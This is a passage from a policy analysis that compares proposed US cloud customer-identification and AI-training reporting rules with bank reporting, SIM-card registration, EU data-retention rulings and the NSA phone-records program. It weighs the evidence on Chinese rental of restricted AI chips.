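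A customer could still have tried to sue. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company with wind-farm projects in Oregon was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond before the president made it sell them. A foreign customer with prepaid servers and years of data in Virginia might make a similar due process claim. Someone abroad who had only hoped to open an account would have a much weaker claim. BIS could have avoided most of this uncertainty by adding a petition procedure and a guaranteed period for customers to download their data.

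### Limiting checks to large customers

Supporters of checks on AI training have a good reply to most of these objections. A dissident's website, a Tor relay or a VPN for relatives needs no AI chips at all, so a rule that covers only very large customers would leave these users alone. Most independent AI work would escape it too. In 2022 EleutherAI, a group made up largely of volunteers, published a language model with 20 billion parameters that it had trained on 96 Nvidia A100 chips. In the units of the November 2026 rule, with 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each chip, that comes to

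96 × 312 × 16 ≈ 479,000 TPP

or about 4 percent of the 12 million at which the rule begins to apply to customers from restricted countries. The people in the identity files of larger customers would mostly be owners and directors of companies that can afford lawyers.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked BIS to exempt products designed, priced and marketed mainly for individuals and small or medium-sized businesses, as long as the provider could suspend accounts for illegal use. For other products, it wanted providers to accept a foreign individual's own statement of identity unless they had a specific reason to doubt it.

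Either approach would protect nearly everyone discussed in this section, but governments would largely lose the use of identity checks against hackers, because hackers rent the same cheap servers as dissidents.

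## Comparison with identity checks and reporting in banking

American banks have reported some of their customers' transactions to the government since the 1970s, and since 2003 they have had to verify the identity of every new customer. The 2024 proposal borrowed much from this system, including the term "customer identification program". The law firm Steptoe found the cloud and bank programs similar in many respects. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues also likened the proposed duties to those of the financial industry.

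Supporters of cloud checks can fairly say that most people already accept an identity check when they open a bank account. But banking rules show how such a system can change over fifty years.

### What banks collect and report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 reduced bank secrecy by letting the Treasury require banks to keep records and file reports. Congress passed it out of concern about criminals and tax evaders who used cash and foreign accounts. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) now runs the system, which also covers casinos, brokers and money-transfer businesses.

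The identity check came after the attacks of September 2001. Under the 2003 rule, a bank must obtain a new customer's name, address and identification number, and the date of birth if the customer is a person. Americans give a taxpayer number, usually their Social Security number, and foreigners may give a passport number. The bank then has a reasonable time to verify the customer's identity with documents, databases or both. It must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes, but it can write down a description of the passport instead of copying it. Since 2018, banks have also had to identify the main owners of most business customers.

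A bank must file a currency transaction report when somebody deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A restaurant that deposits $12,000 in cash after a busy weekend can lead to a report, even though nobody suspects it of anything. Splitting the money into two deposits to avoid the report is a crime.

A bank must use some judgment in deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report. It must file one on transactions of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect a crime or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It must also file if a transaction is unusual for the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

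A bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them, and an employee who deliberately reveals one can go to prison. This secrecy stops a money launderer from moving the funds before investigators arrive, but it also prevents an innocent customer from correcting a mistake. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report.

### How many reports there are and who uses them

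In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FinCEN received 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Together, that is about 72,000 reports a day. Law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search them, and 464 federal, state and local agencies have access to FinCEN's search tool.

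These agencies ran about 2.5 million searches with the tool that year. Some federal agencies can also search the data through their own systems, and they ran another 61.4 million searches, many of which were probably automatic. Investigators do not need a warrant for any of these searches.

The number of people with access is less certain. The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) gives figures for 2019, when about 14,000 people outside FinCEN could search its database directly. Eleven agencies had also received bulk copies and given about 35,000 people access to them. FinCEN had not documented why it began handing out copies, or how it reviewed each agency's request. One banking regulator had a copy for more than ten years without the required written agreement. FinCEN accepted all of the inspector general's recommendations and has since updated most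 of its agreements.

Investigators probably never open most currency transaction reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied the 167 million that businesses filed from 2014 to 2023. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had accessed about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's portal by the end of that period. The figure leaves out access by intelligence agencies and searches of agencies' own copies. An investigator can also read some details on the results screen without opening the report, and one who downloads a batch of 5,000 may read none of them. FinCEN's annual review gives no comparable share for suspicious activity reports.

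The reports look much more useful when measured by the share of investigations linked to them. FinCEN's review found that 88.6 percent of the criminal cases that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one report linked to the main subject, but only 11.7 percent of IRS cases began with a report. Among the FBI's active investigations, the share linked to reports ranged from 15.1 percent for international terrorism to 47.6 percent for a program on organized crime and drugs.

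Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that reports which mostly help after police already suspect somebody could be replaced by warrants. The 275 in the title is an estimate of IRS cases that began with a suspicious activity report. Counting every kind of bank report, the same method gives

2,631 IRS investigations × 0.117 ≈ 308

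This number is still small, but it excludes every other agency. An investigator with a suspect's name also may not know which of thousands of banks to serve with a warrant, and a search of the reports can help identify the right one. Officials told GAO that criminals who try to avoid currency transaction reports often make themselves easier to catch in other ways. Financial institutions flag more than 900,000 apparent attempts to avoid the reports every year.

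*Government watchdog* (ABA Banking Journal, 2022) reports GAO's finding that agencies largely do not collect data on how they use banks' reports or whether the reports affect a case. This makes it hard to tell how many crimes the system solves that police would otherwise have missed. In a later GAO survey, about 90 percent of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports if currency transaction reports had been unavailable, though some would have worked less efficiently.

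### How the courts upheld bank reporting

Soon after the Treasury issued its first rules under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank, a bankers' association, several customers and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged them. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the rules 6–3.

The Court held that requiring banks to keep records was not a search or seizure, because the banks held the records and the government needed legal process to get them. It also held that the banks themselves had no Fourth Amendment right to refuse to report large cash transactions within the United States. It did not decide whether these reports violated customers' rights, because the customers had not shown that they made such transactions. It upheld the requirement to report money crossing the border, partly because the government has broad powers over foreign commerce.

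Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, agreed only because the rules were limited to fairly large transactions. Powell warned that extending the rules significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions, since "financial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs." Without these two justices, the government would have had only four votes.

The government could use *Shultz* to defend both parts of the 2024 cloud proposal. Providers would hold identity files until an investigator demanded them, much as banks do with their records, and the reports on AI training would concern dealings with foreigners. But the reports the Court approved were short and covered large sums of cash. A description of a company's unpublished research reveals considerably more, and *Shultz* does not settle whether a customer could object to such a report.

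Powell's warning has had little practical effect. In 1992 Congress authorized suspicious activity reports, which cover smaller sums and non-cash transactions. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether these reports are constitutional.

### What the Right to Financial Privacy Act added

After the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers had no Fourth Amendment interest in their bank records, Congress gave them some protection through the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The Act generally requires a federal agency seeking a customer's bank records to get the customer's consent or use a subpoena, a warrant or a formal request. The agency usually has to notify the customer. For a subpoena or formal request, the customer then has 10 days, or 14 if the notice came by mail, to object in court before the bank hands over the records.

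The Right to Financial Privacy Act has large gaps. It protects individuals and partnerships of up to five people, but not corporations. It does not bind state or local police, and it has exceptions for intelligence work and most grand jury subpoenas. It also does not apply to reports that federal law requires, so when a bank files a suspicious activity report, the customer gets no notice and no chance to object.

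When investigators demand a bank customer's records, the customer may get a chance to object that a cloud customer would not, because investigators who subpoena a cloud customer's account records don't have to notify the customer. The Stored Communications Act is stricter than banking law in one way, because it generally forbids a provider to volunteer account records, whereas a bank may tell the authorities that it has information about a possible crime.

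### How bank reporting grew

Congress and the Treasury extended the rules to more businesses over the years, and inflation widened them further without a vote. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports in 1972 and has never raised it. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90 percent each year since 2014.

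A higher threshold would also deprive investigators of some evidence. The median cash transaction in the reports that IRS criminal investigators used was $12,000 to about $12,500, so doubling the threshold would have removed more than half of those reports. GAO reported in 2020 that doubling both this threshold and the $5,000 threshold for suspicious activity would have cut banks' currency transaction reports by 65 percent and their suspicious activity reports by 21 percent in 2018.

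The amount of data in each report has grown too. In 2013, FinCEN made electronic filing compulsory and added optional fields such as gender. Banks filled in the gender field on 77 percent of currency transaction reports, partly because FinCEN expects them to include what they know. About 60 percent of law enforcement agencies rarely or never used it.

Banks also collect information they will never report. They have to add up one person's cash transactions over a day, and a teller who accepts $500 in the morning can't know whether the total will pass $10,000 by evening. One large bank told GAO that it therefore recorded the identity of anyone making a cash transaction of $500 or more. Three other large banks read the same rule differently and recorded identities only when a transaction exceeded $10,000. A cloud operator has a similar problem with the November 2026 chip rule if it can't tell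 whether to add different customers' chips together.

### Account closures and searches for other purposes

Regulators can fine a bank heavily for missing suspicious transactions, but the bank loses little by closing one small customer's account. FinCEN's civil penalties totaled more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Some banks therefore avoid whole groups of customers, a practice called "de-risking". In a 2023 strategy, the Treasury named money-transfer businesses and charities that work in dangerous countries among the customers most affected. In 2018, government auditors estimated that about 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money laundering risks.

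Many states allow cannabis businesses, but federal law restricts them. A bank that serves one has to file suspicious activity reports on it even if it sees nothing else wrong. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), these routine filings make up roughly 80 percent of the reports on the industry, while about 13 percent record that the bank has ended the relationship.

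A small cloud host would have much the same incentive to refuse foreign customers. But a customer who loses a server can usually find another abroad, while someone without a bank account may struggle to receive wages or pay rent.

Congressional investigators have also criticized how officials use bank data. In March 2024, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee reported that Bank of America had given the FBI a list of customers who used its cards in the Washington area around 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the Capitol. The bank had not received a subpoena or warrant. An FBI official told the committee that the bureau withdrew the resulting leads because they contained no allegation of a federal crime.

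A second report, in December 2024, counted more than three million warrantless searches of FinCEN's data in 2023. These reports were partisan, and a large number of searches does not by itself prove abuse. But the Bank of America list is relevant to H.R. 9546, the pending bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report some foreign customers, because it shows that a company allowed to volunteer data can end up handing over information about many people who have done nothing wrong.

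### Where the government has cut back

The US government has exempted almost all companies from one large reporting program. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. The Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Reporting began in January 2024, but lawsuits delayed the deadlines, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies. The exemption reduced the number of companies covered from about 32.5 million to 124,000, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026).

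FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only some foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their foreign owners (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). In March 2026, FinCEN held about 16.4 million ownership reports, roughly 15,000 of them from foreign companies. It has said it will delete the information U.S. persons reported.

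The decision shows that a government can abandon a database after building it. But the government dropped the reporting duty only for Americans and kept it for foreigners, whom the cloud proposals also single out. Data centers that check their customers' ownership under the November chip rule will therefore have no complete official register to consult.

The Treasury has been loosening other bank rules as well, with some exceptions.

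| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| August | FinCEN permanently exempts American companies from ownership reports | Less |
| September | Some money-transfer businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions from $1,000 | More |
| September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the department may raise reporting thresholds | Less, if it happens |
| November | FinCEN drops a plan to lower the threshold for identifying people in cross-border transfers | No change |
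| November | FinCEN proposes to end repeated ownership checks when an existing business customer opens another account | Less, if adopted |

*FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the $1,000 rule targets businesses near the border. Bessent told lawmakers that the Treasury might consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Cloud companies could easily copy this idea by asking less of customers with long, uneventful histories.

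The plan that FinCEN dropped in November had been pending for six years, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. It would have lowered the recordkeeping threshold for some international transfers from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*). Gayed (2026) reports in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* that the proposal on repeated ownership checks covers about 5.46 million account openings a year. Banks would still check a company's owners when the company first became a customer.

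FinCEN is also planning a broader overhaul of its money-laundering rules. In October, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether the overhaul would make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

### Cloud proposals compared with bank rules

| | Banks | 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their identity | Every new customer | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, though Americans may have to prove their status |
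| Identity data | Name, address, identification number, date of birth | Name, address, email, phone, payment details, IP addresses with login times |
| Verification | Within a reasonable time, which can be after the account opens | Before the account opens |
| Retention | Five years after the account closes | At least two years after the account closes or was last used |
| Trigger for a report | More than $10,000 in cash in a day, or a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more | Knowing that a deal with a foreigner could result in a large AI model useful in cyberattacks |
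| Deadline | 15 days for cash, usually 30 for suspicious activity | 15 days |
| Secrecy | The bank may not reveal a suspicious activity report | No similar ban, but no duty to tell the customer |
| Access | 464 agencies can search the reports | Reports go to the Commerce Department, with no known plan for a shared database |

The cloud proposal would intrude on many fewer people than banking rules do. Even a threshold much lower than President Biden's 10²⁶ operations would produce far fewer than 26 million reports a year. The provider would also not have to ask for a date of birth or identification number.

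For the customers it did cover, the proposal would require more than the bank rule does. Steptoe notes that the bank identification rule does not require payment details or IP addresses. Banks often keep login records to prevent fraud, but under the cloud proposal the provider would have to store them with the customer's verified identity. Steptoe adds that cloud companies' identification programs would have to include procedures for detecting malicious activity. Banks also monitor transactions, but usually under separate rules.

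A report on AI training would also reveal much more than a report on a cash transaction. A bank might tell FinCEN that a company withdrew $15,000 in cash, which reveals little about its plans, but a report under section 7.308 could disclose an unannounced project. Officials would probably read every AI training report because there would be so few, whereas they never open most currency transaction reports.

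Like the rule on cash deposits, section 7.308 has a trigger that would not depend on suspicion of the customer. But the cash rule's "more than $10,000" is much easier to apply than section 7.308's "could be used" in a cyberattack. The November 2026 chip rule is closer to the cash rule because its threshold is a fixed amount of computing power.

A fixed computing threshold can become outdated much faster than a fixed dollar threshold. The $10,000 cash threshold lost about six-sevenths of its real value in 51 years. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of reaching a fixed number of operations would fall by the same proportion in less than six years. Similarly, reaching the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP now takes about 760 H200 chips, but would take only about 190 chips that were four times as fast. BIS could prevent this by setting a date to review the limit,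 which the Treasury did not do in 1972.

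## Comparison with phone registration and telecom data retention

Governments have asked phone companies to identify their subscribers and to keep records of how those subscribers use their phones. A government can require either one alone. The 2024 cloud proposal combined them, because each foreign customer's file would contain both a verified name and a growing login history. European judges treat these two kinds of data very differently, so their rulings are useful for assessing cloud rules.

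### Registering prepaid SIM cards

Phone customers with a monthly contract normally identify themselves because the company has to bill them. Prepaid customers pay in advance, so a shop can sell them a SIM card without asking who they are. At the end of 2020, 72 percent of mobile subscriptions were prepaid, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, a policy page from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body.

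Most governments now forbid anonymous sales. GSMA's *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2020* (2020) counted 155 countries with mandatory registration in January 2020, while GSMA had put the number at around 90 in 2016. Customers typically give their name, address and national identification number and show proof of identity. Existing customers who miss the deadline lose their service. Some countries want biometric data too. Bangladesh, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates take fingerprints, and China, Nigeria and Singapore use facial recognition, according to Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?*

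Governments mainly justify registration as a way to catch criminals, but there is little evidence that it reduces crime. In 2016 GSMA, the mobile operators' trade group, found no empirical evidence of a direct link between registration and lower crime. Its members pay for registration, so they have a reason to be skeptical, but official reviews also found little benefit. A British expert group concluded in 2007 that compulsory registration would bring investigators no significant new benefits. In 2012 the European Commission asked EU countries for evidence and saw no benefit in a common European rule for criminal investigations or the single market, according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*. That judgment concerned only an EU-wide rule. A registered name can also still help police solve a particular case, even if registration does not reduce overall crime.

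The name on a SIM registration can also be wrong. After gunmen killed about 150 people at a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014, investigators reportedly traced the attackers' SIM cards to a woman with no obvious connection to them. Pakistan then made subscribers verify their cards with fingerprints.

Phone registration has cut off many phones, or threatened to. In February 2023, about 8.6 million of Ghana's 33.7 million active SIM cards were not linked to a national identity card, and the regulator had ordered operators to block them, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric SIM registration soon in Mozambique, Ghana orders block of unlinked lines*. That is about a quarter of active cards, although one person may own several. Phone companies in the Philippines reported that some subscribers could not register because they had no government ID. Privacy International's *SIM Card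 Registration* adds that undocumented migrants can face similar problems.

### Mexico's three attempts

Mexico opened its first registry of mobile phone users, RENAUT, in April 2009. Subscribers could register by text message, so nobody checked that they gave their own names. Some reportedly registered as Felipe Calderón, then the president.

When Mexico's Senate moved to abandon the phone registry, it cited a 40 percent rise in daily extortion calls and an 8 percent rise in kidnappings between 2009 and 2010. Organized crime was growing for other reasons, so these figures do not show that the registry made things worse, but they make it hard to call the registry a success. Senators also worried that police might suspect an innocent person if a criminal used a phone registered in that person's name. Mexico repealed the registry in 2012.

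In April 2021 Mexico's Congress created a national registry, PANAUT, that would collect biometric data to prevent people from registering phones under false names. The Supreme Court struck it down a year later, before it had started operating, holding that it was not necessary in a democratic society.

The current scheme links each line to the owner's CURP, a population registry code that Mexicans use for most official business. Phone companies hold the records, so there is no single national database like the one the court rejected. According to El Imparcial's *Hasta 24 millones de líneas celulares quedarían suspendidas en México* (2026), the government wants to make it harder to use anonymous SIM cards for fraud, extortion and "virtual kidnapping", in which a caller falsely claims to be holding a relative. In June 2026, the regulator replaced the original deadline with staggered ones starting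 on 15 August. It warned that up to 24 million lines could lose service.

*Registro de líneas móviles en México* (El Financiero, 2026) reports that only prepaid customers in Mexico had to register their own lines, because phone companies had already registered customers with contracts. Some customers complained that their company had registered them without asking, which the regulator had allowed for contract lines, according to *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP* (Gutiérrez, 2026). A cloud company could also register customers it already knows without asking them. Those customers would not have to send in documents, but they would have no chance to leave before being registered.

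Companies had deactivated 4.9 million lines by 10 August (Medina, *Desactivan 4.9 millones de líneas de telefonía móvil en México*, 2026). It is hard to tell how many people lost a line they needed, because the regulator expected to remove about 25 million unused lines (El Imparcial, *¿Cuánto cuesta recuperar mi línea telefónica si no la registré con CURP?*, 2026). It is also too early to know whether extortion has fallen.

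The United States never adopted a general phone registration rule, so a customer can pay cash for a prepaid phone without showing identification. Senators Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn proposed an identity requirement in 2010, after a man who had used a prepaid phone tried to bomb Times Square, but Congress did not pass it. Phone companies must still know their customers well enough to keep illegal robocalls off their networks, and a federal rule requires them to keep billing records of long-distance calls for 18 months.

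### Why Europe's retention law failed

The European Union adopted its Data Retention Directive in March 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. It required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not of what they said or wrote. Each country chose a retention period of six months to two years.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* on 8 April 2014. It found that the directive seriously interfered with the rights to privacy and data protection, because call records taken together can reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help, but it held that the directive did not limit the interference to what was strictly necessary.

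The directive covered everybody's traffic data "without any differentiation, limitation, or exception", as the Council of the European Union's *Future rules on data retention in the European Union* (2025) summarizes the ruling. It required records of calls to be kept even for people with no connection to any crime. The Court also objected that the directive did not match the retention period to the usefulness of the data, set no objective limit on which crimes officials could use it for, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access.

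Governments hoped that shorter retention periods would satisfy the Court. Germany passed a law requiring providers to keep location data for four weeks and most other traffic data for ten, but the Court ruled against it too in 2022. Even a few weeks of records about the whole population can reveal a lot about each person.

### How the Court loosened the rules

The Court has been much more lenient about identity data. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police investigating the theft of a wallet and phone wanted the names of anyone who had put a new SIM card into the stolen phone over 12 days. The Court held that they could ask for these names even though the crime was not especially serious, because a name and address alone reveal little about a person's private life.

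In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French surveillance law, the Court allowed countries to require companies to keep everyone's identity data, with no fixed time limit, to investigate any crime. Countries may also require companies to keep everyone's source IP addresses, the addresses from which people connect, but only for a limited time and only to fight serious crime or threats to public or national security.

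A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in April 2024, went further. France was using IP addresses to identify people who shared copyrighted files, which is rarely a serious crime. The Court accepted this on the condition that companies kept IP addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody could combine the two into a picture of a person's private life. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) report in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* that scholars disagree about whether this was a change of direction or an exception for one unusual scheme.

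| Data | May a country make companies keep it for everyone? | What officials may use it for | Must a court or independent body approve access first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address and similar identity data | Yes | Any crime | Usually not |
| Source IP addresses, kept strictly separate | Yes, for a limited time | Any crime | Usually not, unless the result would reveal private life |
| Source IP addresses, without that separation | Yes, for a limited time | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | Yes |
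| Other traffic and location data | Only during a serious threat to national security; otherwise retention must be targeted | Serious crime if targeted, or national security | Yes |

The Court may soon loosen the rule in the last row as well. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, proposed in September 2026 that countries could require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data if strict technical separation prevented anyone from combining the different types. He still thought that a Belgian law failed because it required no real separation and let providers decide which data they needed and extend the retention period, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). His opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule.

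### New European plans

Since 2014, EU countries have had widely different retention laws, and some have had none. Police complain that companies in other countries often delete records before a request arrives. The European Commission's *Commission presents Roadmap* (2025) reports that 85 percent of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence and that the Commission will assess new retention rules.

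The Commission suggested that it might propose a law by the end of June 2026. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that in July the Commission still had not published the assessment, and that a proposal looked less certain because at least one influential country had reservations. Germany has its own bill, which would require internet access providers to keep IP addresses for three months.

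A new EU data retention law could well reach cloud companies. The Council of the European Union lists hosting providers, cloud storage and VPNs among the services that governments suggested covering. Most governments want companies to keep data for about a year, with a minimum of six months. Microsoft has asked for a narrower law, limited to subscriber details and traffic data that providers already hold, with possible exemptions for companies that serve other businesses.

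Figures from 2011 suggest that a year would cover most requests. About 90 percent of the data police asked for was no more than six months old, and about 70 percent no more than three. But police cannot get records that companies have already deleted, so their requests partly reflect how long companies keep data. A later study for the Commission found that police mostly asked for data up to a year old in countries with mandatory retention, and three to six months old elsewhere. Hackers may also go unnoticed for much longer than other criminals.

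There is more evidence that data retention reduces crime than that SIM registration does, although it is still thin. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 study of 11 EU countries from 2000 to 2019, the first of its kind, which found that crime fell after countries introduced retention. The effect took at least a year to appear and grew over time. It seemed to come more from people's awareness that companies were keeping records than from arrests. The researchers could not randomly assign retention laws to countries, so other changes may explain part of the fall. If deterrence does explain it, the same awareness might also discourage lawful activity.

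Digital-rights groups prefer a "quick freeze" to storing everyone's records in advance. Under a quick freeze, police who suspect a crime order a company to preserve particular records. Governments reply that the data may already be gone by then. A freeze would work well for a cloud server that is still running, but poorly for one that a hacker rented for two days last year.

### The NSA's phone records

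In the United States, the government itself collected phone records in bulk. From 2006, under secret court orders, phone companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of most Americans' calls. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not names or conversations, and the NSA kept them for five years. Its lawyers relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 ruling on dialed numbers. Edward Snowden revealed the program in June 2013.

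The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified files, reviewed the program and reported in January 2014. It found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In one case the program had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack. Three of the board's five members considered the program unlawful and recommended ending it. The other two disagreed, and one of them argued that a program could be valuable without having stopped a plot.

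A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorized the program, and the next month Congress passed a law that ended bulk collection that November. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to get the records of a suspect's contacts and of those people's contacts. Even so, it received more than 434 million records in 2018 under orders that covered only 11 targets. That year it also deleted all the records it had collected under the new system, because phone companies had sent some that it was not entitled to have. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and its legal authority expired in March 2020. The oversight board found that the new system had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

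The 2024 cloud proposal would have been far less sweeping than the NSA's collection of phone records, because providers would have kept most of the records and reported only large training runs. The NSA's experience would be more relevant if officials later asked for everyone's records, or for those of everyone connected to a suspect.

### How cloud rules would fare under the European test

An EU country that copied American or Indian cloud rules would have to satisfy the Court of Justice. In its 2020 French ruling, the Court limited what phone companies can be required to keep, and also held that a country may not make hosting companies keep their users' personal data indiscriminately.

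A duty to record every customer's name and address would probably be upheld, even in a rule as broad as India's. A duty to record payment details is less certain to be upheld, because a card number or Bitcoin address can lead to a list of purchases. A rule that covered only foreigners might be harder to defend than one that covered everybody. In *Huber* (2008), the Court held that Germany could not use a register of foreign residents to fight crime by other EU citizens when it had no equivalent register for Germans. If Germany copied the 2024 proposal, it would probably have to treat the researcher in Lisbon like a German customer.

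Login histories would be much harder to defend. The 2024 proposal would have had providers store them with the customer's verified name, without the separation that the Court required that year. It would also have let providers decide how long to keep the data after the two-year minimum. Szpunar objected to similar freedom in the Belgian law.

The same distinction applies to retention periods. Germany keeps phone subscribers' identity data for about a year after their contract ends, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the German rule for prepaid SIM cards in *Breyer v. Germany* (2020). Keeping a cloud customer's name for two years might therefore be acceptable if the government explained why investigators needed the data that long. India's five years would be harder to justify. Neither period looks defensible for login records. Germany's new bill would require IP addresses to be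 kept for only three months.

The American proposal was meant to trace people who use servers for cyberattacks, but it did not limit later use of the records to those cases. The lack of a limit would be acceptable in Europe when police want a name, but not when they want the login histories stored in the same file. India's rule has a similar problem because CERT-In can demand information about cyber incidents that are not serious crimes.

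A government might call the whole scheme a national security measure, since the Court of Justice allows broader retention on that ground. But the threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, and each order needs a time limit and independent review. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that France has claimed such a threat continuously since 1994, and that French courts accept this claim while some scholars consider it an evasion. The American emergency behind the cloud rules dates from 2015, and presidents have renewed it every year, but yearly renewal alone probably wouldn't satisfy the Court of Justice.

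Both rules would probably fail the requirement for independent approval wherever they cover more than identity data. In a 2021 Estonian case, the Court held that even a public prosecutor could not authorize access to traffic and location data, because a prosecutor also takes part in the criminal case. Neither CERT-In nor an American agency that signs its own subpoena for login records is more independent than that prosecutor. The main cloud proposals could meet the requirement fairly easily if officials needed a judge's approval before obtaining login histories.

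Reports under section 7.308 are harder to assess because the Court has never ruled on anything quite like them. They would cover only a few large customers, which counts in their favor. A clear computing threshold would probably satisfy the Court's demand for objective criteria, but a criterion based on "capabilities" useful in a cyberattack might be too vague. The reports would also send login histories to the government automatically, with no judge involved. The Court would probably object to this even if it accepted a short notice naming the company and the size of its training run.

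The November 2026 chip rule would probably do best before the Court. It has a numerical threshold and mainly requires information about who owns a company and where it is headquartered. In a 2022 case from Luxembourg, the Court objected to publishing owners' names, but not to giving them to the authorities. The exception for recommender systems would be the most doubtful part if data centers monitored customers' work to check that they qualified and kept detailed logs of what each customer ran.

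## Whether the checks work and whether less data would do

A European court would ask whether a cloud identity check is necessary, and a check that catches nobody is hardly necessary. No known published study has measured whether identity checks reduce attacks from rented servers. India's rule has applied since 2022, but there are no public figures on how it changed abuse. The evidence on AI chips is better, because journalists and researchers have documented many Chinese rentals.

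### The case for checks

Chinese organizations have rented chips that they could not buy. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services. This came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The Carnegie Endowment counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese organizations that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

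In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The deal was legal at the time, but it was about 45 times the limit above which the November 2026 rule now requires a license. That limit is equivalent to about 330 B200s, by the conversion in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

Nobody outside the industry knows how much US cloud compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that it is equivalent to between 670,000 and 9 million Nvidia H100 chips. The lower figure comes from news reports of actual rentals. The upper figure includes nearly every advanced chip on the global rental market that American AI labs had not already taken. King thought the true figure was probably near the low end.

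The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calculates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that even the lower figure would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent in 2026. According to King, analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about a million H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* still treats China's total computing power as an open question.

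Officials can hardly set a sensible limit on something they cannot measure to within a factor of ten. That is a good argument for some kind of reporting, but only of totals. Cloud companies could tell the Commerce Department how many chips they rent to customers from each country without naming the customers.

Others want cloud providers to identify their customers. Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher, proposes know-your-customer rules as one of several cloud reforms in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Ramzanali argues that anonymous access to large-scale computing can enable cyberattacks and unauthorized AI training, and that checks would not hinder legitimate customers. FDD Action, an advocacy group, makes a similar demand in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

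The fellow at the Center for a New American Security also responds to the criticism that identity checks amount to surveillance, arguing that they would not show officials what customers store or compute and that banks already collect similar information. This is a fair reply about names and addresses, but it is less convincing about reports on AI training, because a few numbers can reveal an unannounced project.

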